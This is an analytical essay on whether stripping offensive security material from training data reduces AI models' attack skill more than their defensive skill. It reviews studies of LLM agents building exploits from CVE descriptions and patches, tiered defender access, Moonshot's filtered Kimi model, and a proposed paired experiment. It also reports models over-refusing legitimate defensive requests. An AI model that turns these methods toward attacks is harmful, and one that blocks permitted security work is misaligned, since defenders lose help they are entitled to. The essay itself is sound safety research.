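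A flaw found in a binary can be described in as much detail as one found in source code, so treating the two differently relies on a guess about who is asking. That guess will sometimes be wrong, because attackers can read open-source code as easily as anyone else, and a hospital that depends on a device whose maker has gone out of business may have only the binary. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to search binaries for flaws.

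The case is harder when a company has only a supplier's binary and suspects that it contains a backdoor. Until the search is over, nobody can tell whether the company is reverse-engineering malware, which is benign, or looking for vulnerabilities in a binary, which Anthropic blocks. That depends on whether the suspicious code is malicious or an honest mistake.

### Access for verified defenders

Many defenders have run into high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic now relax their safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked.

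OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and covers work such as finding vulnerabilities, analyzing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red adds specialized models for authorized security testing and exploit research. OpenAI tested its models on requests about advanced attacks, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of the requests with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized model in Red, completed 95.0%.

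These figures measure how often the models refuse, not what they can do. On ExploitBench's standard setting, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI does not explain why a model that refuses nearly all requests about advanced attacks will develop exploits in a benchmark, but the benchmark may look like authorized research. In any case, the knowledge is in the model at both levels of access.

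Testing a patch is hard to classify as Blue or Red. OpenAI puts patch validation in Blue and proof-of-concept exploits in Red, but checking a patch usually requires an input that triggers the flaw, which is a proof of concept. Ullah and colleagues point out that when the sqlparse developers fixed their flaw, they added a test that closely resembles the published exploit. OpenAI's own categories also overlap, since it lists malware analysis under both defensive operations and authorized offensive testing.

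Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has drawn a similar line. Its Defense Access covers malware analysis, detection rules, and sorting and validating reported vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds exploit development, and a third tier is for testing critical systems such as power grids. Someone who maintains a program alone might receive a file that crashes it and want to know whether an attacker could use the bug to take control. Defense Access covers confirming the crash, but finding out how serious the bug is may require developing an exploit. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, so this maintainer might have to fix the bug without knowing how serious it is.

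Both companies allow a good deal of explanation, though neither treats it as harmless in itself. Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits because people can sometimes build them from public vulnerability reports or patches. OpenAI publishes some explanations itself. After GPT-5.6-Cyber found a flaw in V8 and Google repaired it, OpenAI explained that the compiler had skipped a safety check when converting values to integers. It outlined what an attacker could gain but did not publish a program that triggers the flaw. How much withholding that program protects anyone depends on whether a reader or a model can work it out from the explanation.

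### Exploits from a public description

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure this. The researchers gave GPT-4 access to 15 systems with known flaws, mostly web applications. With the public description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) at least once in five attempts, although only 40% of individual attempts succeeded. Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7%). Nine other models exploited none, even with the descriptions.

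Without a description, GPT-4 had to find each flaw as well as exploit it, so the drop from 87% to 7% reflects both difficulties. It named the right flaw in five of the 15 systems but exploited only one of those five, an early example of a model recognizing flaws that it failed to exploit. The result also suggests that the descriptions did more than identify the flaws, since GPT-4 exploited most of them when it had the descriptions. The descriptions may have supplied the flaw's location or trigger, or kept GPT-4 from spending effort on wrong ideas.

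Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and it exploited nine of those, so it had not simply memorized the exploits. But it could search the web, where other people may have published exploits. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models, so the 7% figure is now weak evidence of what a model can do without a description.

### Taking information away

Ullah and colleagues ran CVE-GENIE, a system of cooperating agents that mainly use OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, on a larger and more recent set of flaws. The agents collect public information about a flaw, install the vulnerable software, write an exploit, and write a program that checks whether the exploit worked. CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 flaws (51%) at an average cost of $2.77 each. All the flaws became public after the models' training data ended, and 231 of the 428 had no published proof of concept.

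A published proof of concept helped, but less than one might expect. Across the 25 most common types of flaw, CVE-GENIE succeeded 56% of the time when the public advisory included one and 43% of the time when it didn't. Flaws with a published proof of concept may differ in other ways, such as being easier to trigger.

The researchers removed parts of the records for 15 flaws that CVE-GENIE had reproduced consistently, to see which information mattered. An advisory is a public notice about a flaw, often with technical details.

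| Information available | Flaws reproduced | The sqlparse flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 15 of 15 | Reproduced |
| No advisory or proof of concept | 11 of 15 | Reproduced in 9 minutes for $0.67 |
| No patch | 10 of 15 | Reproduced about as easily as with everything |
| Official description only | 9 of 15 | Reproduced on the second attempt, after 20 minutes and $4.50 in total |

Patches helped mainly by showing where the flaw was. Without a patch, CVE-GENIE sometimes explored unrelated code until it used up its budget. When the advisory was missing, most failures came from installing the software or checking the result, and fewer from writing the exploit. Knowing a flaw's location therefore helps attackers, but defenders also need it to repair the code.

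The results overstate how well a bare description works. The researchers deliberately chose easy flaws, and even the shortest version of the record can contain the trigger, as it does for sqlparse. The perfect score with full information also results from how they chose the flaws, so some of the decline could be ordinary variation between runs.

### Adding context in steps

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, instead added information in six steps, testing 17 models on 68 flaws. The models first received only the official description of each flaw, then also its CVE number, and then various combinations of a structured record from the US National Vulnerability Database, a security advisory and related material from GitHub.

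Scores rose substantially when the models received the database record, and later additions made much less difference. But the steps measure how many sources a model received, not how deeply those sources explained the flaw. A good official description might contain more useful detail than a vague advisory.

The researchers did not run any of the exploits. Instead, GPT-5.2 compared each one with a published exploit and awarded up to 26 points, some of them for clear documentation and for avoiding damage. With both the database record and the advisory, the models scored as follows on flaws that let an attacker run code on another machine:

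| Model | Score out of 26 |
|---|---|
| o3 | 16.96 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 14.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.37 |
| GPT-4o | 7.09 |
| GPT-5 | 4.10 |

These scores are not success rates, and an exploit that looks convincing may fail when run. GPT-5's score is also a poor measure of its skill. The model refused more than 82% of exploit requests in early tests, and its low score may reflect the same tendency to refuse, although the scores exclude rejected answers.

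The models may have remembered some of the published exploits. A CVE number is a convenient cue for recalling a particular exploit, so a large gain when the number first appeared would have suggested memorization. The main reported gain came one step later, which is mildly reassuring, but a model could also recall a well-known flaw from its description.

Chen and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on exploits for more than 4,500 flaws. Its score on the flaws in the table rose from 6.58 to 9.38, but its score on path traversal, in which an attacker gets a program to open files outside its permitted folder, fell from 13.53 to 10.18. The researchers suggest that path traversal attacks tend to follow simple patterns. If so, removing finished exploits from a model's training data would do little to prevent it from producing these attacks, because the model could do fairly well without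 studying those exploits.

### Starting from the patch

A patch can reveal a flaw before anyone has explained it. *Pocevolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,803 catalogued flaws and found that 97.1% had a public patch before the flaw became public. The median gap was 18 days.

Their system, PoCEvolve, tries to build an exploit during that gap. It receives the patch and the program's code, but no vulnerability report. A language model first explains the patch by naming the type of flaw, identifying the affected function, and describing what is wrong. The system then writes exploits from this explanation and tests them. If they keep failing, it uses the failures to revise its instructions to the model. The researchers tested it on 190 flaws in JavaScript packages, both with a simple request to the model and with PoCGen, an earlier system that combines a language model with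 automatic program analysis.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 19.5% | 77.9% |
| Simple request, with PoCEvolve's revisions | 28.4% | 85.3% |
| PoCGen | 48.4% | 64.2% |
| PoCGen, with PoCEvolve's revisions | 58.4% | 79.5% |

The choice of model made the largest difference. With a simple request, Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded four times as often as GPT-4o-mini. PoCGen's extra analysis helped GPT-4o-mini a great deal but made Qwen3.7-Plus perform worse. No configuration averaged more than 25 cents or 53 minutes per flaw, so an attacker could easily finish within 18 days.

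Tran and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini detailed vulnerability reports for a larger set of 559 flaws. PoCGen succeeded 64.6% of the time, and PoCEvolve's revisions raised that to 71.7%. Both rates are higher than those for patches alone, which suggests that a good explanation helps a weak model. But the two sets of flaws differ too much for an exact comparison.

Recall is a more serious worry here than in Ullah and colleagues' study. The flaws that Tran and colleagues discuss individually date from 2018 to 2021, so Qwen3.7-Plus may have seen exploits for them during training. They answer that recall would help the competing methods just as much. This is a good defense of the comparison between methods, but it doesn't show that Qwen3.7-Plus would do as well on new flaws, or that it is really four times as good as GPT-4o-mini.

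Defenders also need to explain patches. A company deciding whether to install an update tonight or next week wants to know what kind of flaw the update repairs and which function the flaw affects. To build an exploit, PoCEvolve first produces the same explanation. When it gets the explanation wrong, for example by choosing a plausible but unaffected function, the exploit often fails.

### Whether description and coding skill add up to an attack

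These studies support an argument against filtering exploits out of training data. Defenders need descriptions of flaws, so these have to stay in the data or at least be available to the model. A model that is good at programming can turn a description into exploit code on request, so removing the exploits would achieve little.

The argument looks largely right for many flaws in web applications and software libraries. Turning an explanation of such a flaw into an exploit takes little work and costs a few dollars at most. A filter that left descriptions of these flaws in place would probably not stop a strong model from attacking an unpatched website.

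But the studies mostly tested easy targets. CVE-GENIE reproduced 73% of the flaws in libraries and frameworks, 18% of those in desktop applications, and one of 13 in blockchain and financial software. Only 3% of the flaws in the CVE-GENIE study concerned memory safety. All the flaws in Tran and colleagues' study belonged to five types, none of which requires an attacker to corrupt a program's memory.

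The standard for success also varied by flaw. CVE-GENIE could count a memory error as reproduced if the exploit set off a sanitizer's warning, which falls far short of controlling the machine. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.7 triggered more than half of the flaws when given their patches but never gained full control. Even a complete explanation of how to trigger such flaws leaves most of the attacker's work undone, so removing material on exploitation techniques could still matter.

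Opus 5's results on the same benchmark suggest that this protection may shrink as models get better at programming. But coding skill alone was not enough for o3 in 2025. When Ullah and colleagues replaced CVE-GENIE's team of agents with a single agent, it reproduced none of the 15 easy flaws, even with the full public record.

The argument's greatest weakness is that none of these studies tested the effects of description and coding skill separately. When a model turns a description into an exploit, it may be relying on general programming skill or on hundreds of similar exploits from its training. Ullah and colleagues kept the tested flaws out of the training data, which rules out memory of those exploits but not familiarity with the techniques.

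Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same descriptions to a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one, starting with the class of a flaw and then adding its cause, location and trigger. If the filtered model explained flaws just as well but wrote fewer working exploits at every level of detail, the missing material would matter for attacking but not for explaining. If it wrote as many working exploits as the unfiltered model once it had the cause and location, the filter would give little protection against anyone who can get those details from a patch.

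## What happens to models trained without offensive material

Moonshot has come closest to the paired comparison that would settle the filterer's argument. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it compared the model with an otherwise similar version whose training data still contained security material. But the published results cover only how well the models carry out attacks, not how well they recognize them. Evidence on whether a filtered model can recognize what it was not taught comes from other subjects, such as toxic language and medicine.

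### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. As this training grew, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes two sources of this improvement that Moonshot identified. One was security material in the text used for mid-training, when developers continue pretraining on more selected data. The other was security tasks in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led the model to succeed at a task. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

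It measured the effect with an internal test called xdev-bench-hard. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the test recreates real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. The agent receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It must write an exploit that runs arbitrary code on an isolated machine and retrieves a secret string. Protective measures are on, there is no strict time limit, and one success in three attempts is enough.

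The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81.0%. Moonshot has not published the test, and neither Maier nor Antipov gives the number of tasks. Constantin reports two more scores, 33.3% for Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and all four scores are consistent with a test of 21 tasks (19, 17, 7 and 18 solved). If so, the released version solved two fewer tasks than the unfiltered one, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time.

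Allowing three attempts may also hide part of the effect. If attempts were independent and every task were equally hard, the two versions would succeed in about 54% and 43% of single attempts.

Either way, the released model is still good at attacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot had aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability, which is a much weaker goal than making the model harmless.

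The effect may have been small partly because the filter was applied after Kimi K3's pretraining, which presumably included exploits and accounts of intrusions. The released model therefore had less training in carrying out attacks than its twin, but it had probably still learned about them.

The results also weaken a suggestion by The Decoder that Kimi K3 was bad at exploits because its training contained little offensive material. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, even though Moonshot had removed security data from the added training. Moonshot thinks that better programming, debugging and persistence over long tasks improve a model's hacking without any special training.

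### What is known about the filtered model's defensive skill

Moonshot's comparison, as Maier and Antipov describe it, contains no test of defense. The overview chart in Moonshot's post covers 14 evaluations of coding, science and knowledge work.

The Cyber Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), an outside company that tests AI models, fills part of the gap. It combines three benchmarks in which agents have to find vulnerabilities in source code. In two of them, agents also have to repair the vulnerabilities without breaking the program. One benchmark also requires them to reproduce memory errors, but none requires a working exploit. Franzen (2026) gives the index scores in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

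| Model | Moonshot's exploit test | Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 41% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | No published score |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released | 81.0% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 57% |

The filtered model is useful for defense. It scored 95% on the memory-error benchmark, up from 58% for Kimi K3. It also did better than DeepSeek's model on the defensive index and slightly worse on the exploit test, as we would expect if the filter mainly affected the ability to attack. However, the difference on the exploit test may amount to a single task, and the two companies' models differ in many other ways.

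The most important score, the unfiltered version's on the index, is missing. If it would also have been about 64%, defenders lost almost nothing from filtering. If it would have been 75%, they lost more than attackers did. The index also leaves out intrusion detection and incident response, where knowledge of attackers' habits probably matters more than it does in code review.

### Anthropic's attempt with Claude Opus 4.7

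Earlier in 2026, Anthropic experimented during training with reducing a model's cyber capabilities more than its other capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. A developer could do this by filtering the training data or by changing the practice tasks or the rewards.

In the comparison Anthropic published with Opus 4.7, the model scored 73.1% on CyberGym, where an agent has to trigger a flaw from a short description. The older Opus 4.6 scored 73.8% and Mythos Preview 83.1%. If the test covered all 1,507 flaws in the benchmark, the gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 would be about 11 flaws, too few to distinguish from chance. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi also judged the two Opus models' cyber abilities to be similar.

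The Decoder reports that other skills improved in the meantime, with a score on document reasoning rising from 57.1% to 80.6% and a large improvement in coding. Cyber and coding scores usually rise together, so the level cyber score is some evidence that the reduction worked. But without an Opus 4.7 trained the ordinary way, nobody can say how high the cyber score would otherwise have been.

CyberGym is also an awkward measure of success for this purpose, because maintainers confirm a report by triggering the flaw it describes. If Anthropic's training kept the score down, it also limited a skill that defenders use. Opus 4.7 tended to dismiss flaws early as unexploitable, which lowered its score on ExploitGym. In code review, the same tendency could lead it to reject real reports. It is unknown whether the selective training caused this tendency.

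### Toxic text and medical text

Two experiments on other subjects bear directly on whether a model can recognize what it was not taught, and they seem to disagree.

Longpre and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on differently filtered versions of the same text. They used Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how toxic a passage is, to remove documents that scored above a chosen threshold. Then they measured how often each model produced toxic text and how well it identified toxic text written by people.

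Stricter toxicity filters made the models less toxic but also worse at identifying toxicity. Removing the least toxic documents instead improved their ability to identify it. This supports the weak claim that seeing examples improves recognition. The stricter filters also lowered scores on other tasks, such as answering questions, so the models may have become worse at identifying toxicity partly because they were trained on less varied text.

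*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The researchers filtered individual medical tokens rather than deleting whole documents. In one version, the model read these tokens but was not trained to predict them. In another, a blank marker replaced them. After filtering, the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, were about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

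The researchers then trained the models to refuse medical questions. The filtered models learned this better than the unfiltered ones, the opposite of what we would expect if a model had to know a subject to recognize it.

The results most likely differ because the tasks require different kinds of recognition. A model can refuse a question about blood pressure tablets by recognizing only that the subject is medicine, but to identify a toxic post, it has to tell an insult from a news report that quotes the insult, or from a joke between friends that uses the same words. A model can learn these fine distinctions from examples of both toxic and harmless text.

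Unfamiliarity may also have helped the filtered models refuse medical questions. If a model has learned almost no medicine, medical text is unlike most of what it can predict, and refusal training can teach it to refuse text that differs in this way. The refusal training also included medical questions, so the models did not have to recognize a subject that was absent from their training.

Cybersecurity has tasks of both kinds. A filtered model could probably learn to recognize a request for help with hacking, because that is a matter of identifying the topic. Spotting an intruder in a company's logs is more like identifying toxicity, because intruders use the same logins and commands as administrators. If the model treated unfamiliar activity as suspicious, it would have the same problem as anomaly detectors and might flag a new backup script as readily as an intruder's program.

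One possible compromise builds on the version in which the model reads the filtered tokens without learning to predict them. Many write-ups of attacks contain exploit code followed by an explanation. A developer could leave both in the training data but train the model to predict only the explanation. The model would then practice reading exploits and describing what they do, but not writing them. It might still learn something about writing them from the explanations, so the developer would have to test for that.

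### What filtering removes and spares

The clearest evidence that filtering can remove knowledge comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which compared models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about biological threats and did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tests.

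Filtering out text about biological threats was also far harder to undo than suppressing the knowledge after training. The researchers tested this by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. Cisco's researchers used about 17 times as much text to teach Llama about security, so a well-funded attacker could train the filtered models on more. Antipov notes that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to restore what Moonshot removed from Kimi.

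Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's study of weapons knowledge (Chen, Tucker et al.). Accuracy on questions about harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. Its general knowledge and its ability to predict prose and code did not get noticeably worse.

In both studies, filtering removed some dangerous knowledge without affecting distantly related skills. Neither study tested the skill closest to the filtered material, which would be recognizing a dangerous experiment from laboratory records or explaining why an equipment purchase is suspicious. A filter could ruin that skill without affecting how well a model handles history or programming.

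Cyberattacks also differ from biological weapons in how much a model can work out for itself. A model cannot deduce the result of a laboratory experiment it has never read about, but an exploit follows from the program's code, and a strong model can often build one from a description of the flaw. Filtering is therefore likely to weaken a model's knowledge of biology more than its ability to carry out cyberattacks. For the same reason, a filtered model may still recognize attacks. If it understands programs, it can see that a script copies a customer database to an outside address and then deletes the logs, even if it has never read about such a theft.

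### Supplying descriptions of attacks when the model needs them

A developer might accept some loss of knowledge if users could supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use information about biological threats when the prompt or a search tool provided it. They treated this as a weakness, since an attacker could provide the information too. But it is useful to defenders, because a company could give a filtered model descriptions of current attacks along with the company's logs.

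Such descriptions can be chosen to help defenders more than attackers. Suppose a log shows that an accountant's account created a scheduled task at 2 a.m. A filtered model might see nothing wrong. A note given to the model could explain that intruders often schedule programs to keep their access after a restart, and that the analyst should check who created the task and what it runs. The note contains no exploit and would not get anyone into the network.

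An expert's guide helped GPT-5-Mini write detection rules, but the model's training data already covered attacks. *Deep Ignorance* better tests whether passages can help a model that lacks the relevant background, though answering a question about a passage is easier than applying it to thousands of log entries.

A harder problem is knowing which description to supply. A model investigating an alert can use the alert to decide what to look up. A model reading ordinary logs has to detect something odd before it will search for an explanation, and a filtered model may never detect it. The operator could avoid this by supplying a large catalogue of attacks in advance. Kimi K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, enough for a long catalogue, but a model might not apply every entry. Programmers given a 22-item security checklist found no more flaws than those who were only asked to think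 about security.

Text supplied in the prompt also restores some of the model's ability to attack, particularly if it includes proofs of concept or explains how to get around protective measures. If the model's weights are open, nobody can stop an attacker from adding such material. Filtering the training data would still force the attacker to spend time and effort finding the right material, and it would protect most against attacks that require skill a few pages of text cannot convey.

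### The missing experiment

No published study has trained a model without material about cyberattacks and measured how well it carries out and recognizes attacks. Researchers could do this by training several versions of one model that differ only in how much of this material a filter removes. The filter could remove material in the order below, which follows the levels of detail in a description of a flaw and starts with what defenders need least.

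| Version | Removed from the training data |
|---|---|
| Control | Random text only |
| Narrow filter | Working exploits and attack tools |
| Medium filter | Also explanations of exploitation techniques and of ways around protective measures |
| Wide filter | Also proofs of concept and detailed accounts of real intrusions |
| Very wide filter | Also descriptions of individual vulnerabilities and of whole classes of them |

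Every version should lose the same amount of text, with random documents removed to make up the difference. Otherwise a model could do worse just because it had less to learn from, which may explain part of what Longpre and colleagues found. The filter also has to cover every stage of training, including the practice tasks. Moonshot applied its filter late, so its results could not show what a model does when it has never read about attacks.

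Each version would then take four kinds of test.

| Skill | Material | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection | Several days of company logs, some without any intrusion | Malicious events found, and false alarms |
| Code judgment | Flawed programs, their repaired versions, and changes with planted backdoors | Correct verdicts given for the right reason |
| Explanation | Records of intrusions that happened after the training data ends | Correct findings about how the intruder got in and what they did |
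| Exploitation | Known flaws, described in increasing detail | The highest stage reached, from a crash to arbitrary code execution |

The recognition tests need harmless cases, because a filtered model might keep its detection rate by flagging everything unfamiliar. The researchers should also run each test with an ordinary request, with an explicit instruction to look for security problems, and with descriptions of attacks in the prompt. As with the human code reviewers, the instruction would show whether a filtered model missed attacks only because it wasn't checking for them. If the model matches an unfiltered one only when it gets the descriptions, it lacked knowledge that an operator can supply. If it still does worse with the descriptions, the examples removed from its training would have taught it something that descriptions don't.

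The test sets need to be much larger than Moonshot's appears to be. Suppose two versions judge the same cases and disagree on 20% of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five percentage points, researchers would need about 625 cases. They should also train more than one copy of each version, since two models can differ by chance even when they learn from the same data.

Cost is the main obstacle to this comparison. The models in *Deep Ignorance* and the token-filtering study were small enough to train many times, but models of that size would probably fail at both exploiting a browser and investigating an intrusion. If every version scored near zero, researchers would learn nothing from comparing them. A model large enough to do both tasks would cost far more to train once, let alone five times. Researchers might use a small model for easier tasks, such as judging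 short programs and crashing simple ones, and then have a large developer repeat only the most informative pair of versions.

The results could easily differ from task to task. For example, the medium filter might cut full exploits from 40% of attempts to 10%, accuracy in judging code from 80% to 79%, and the share of malicious log events found from 60% to 45%. The filterer would then be right about code review, and the practitioner would be right that people who watch networks need to know what attackers do. A developer might then release the filtered model for programmers and give security teams either an unfiltered one or a library of attack descriptions.

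Moonshot could do a small part of this now, because it has already trained both versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Running the unfiltered version on the Cyber Index and a set of intrusion logs would show how much the late filter reduced the model's usefulness to defenders.
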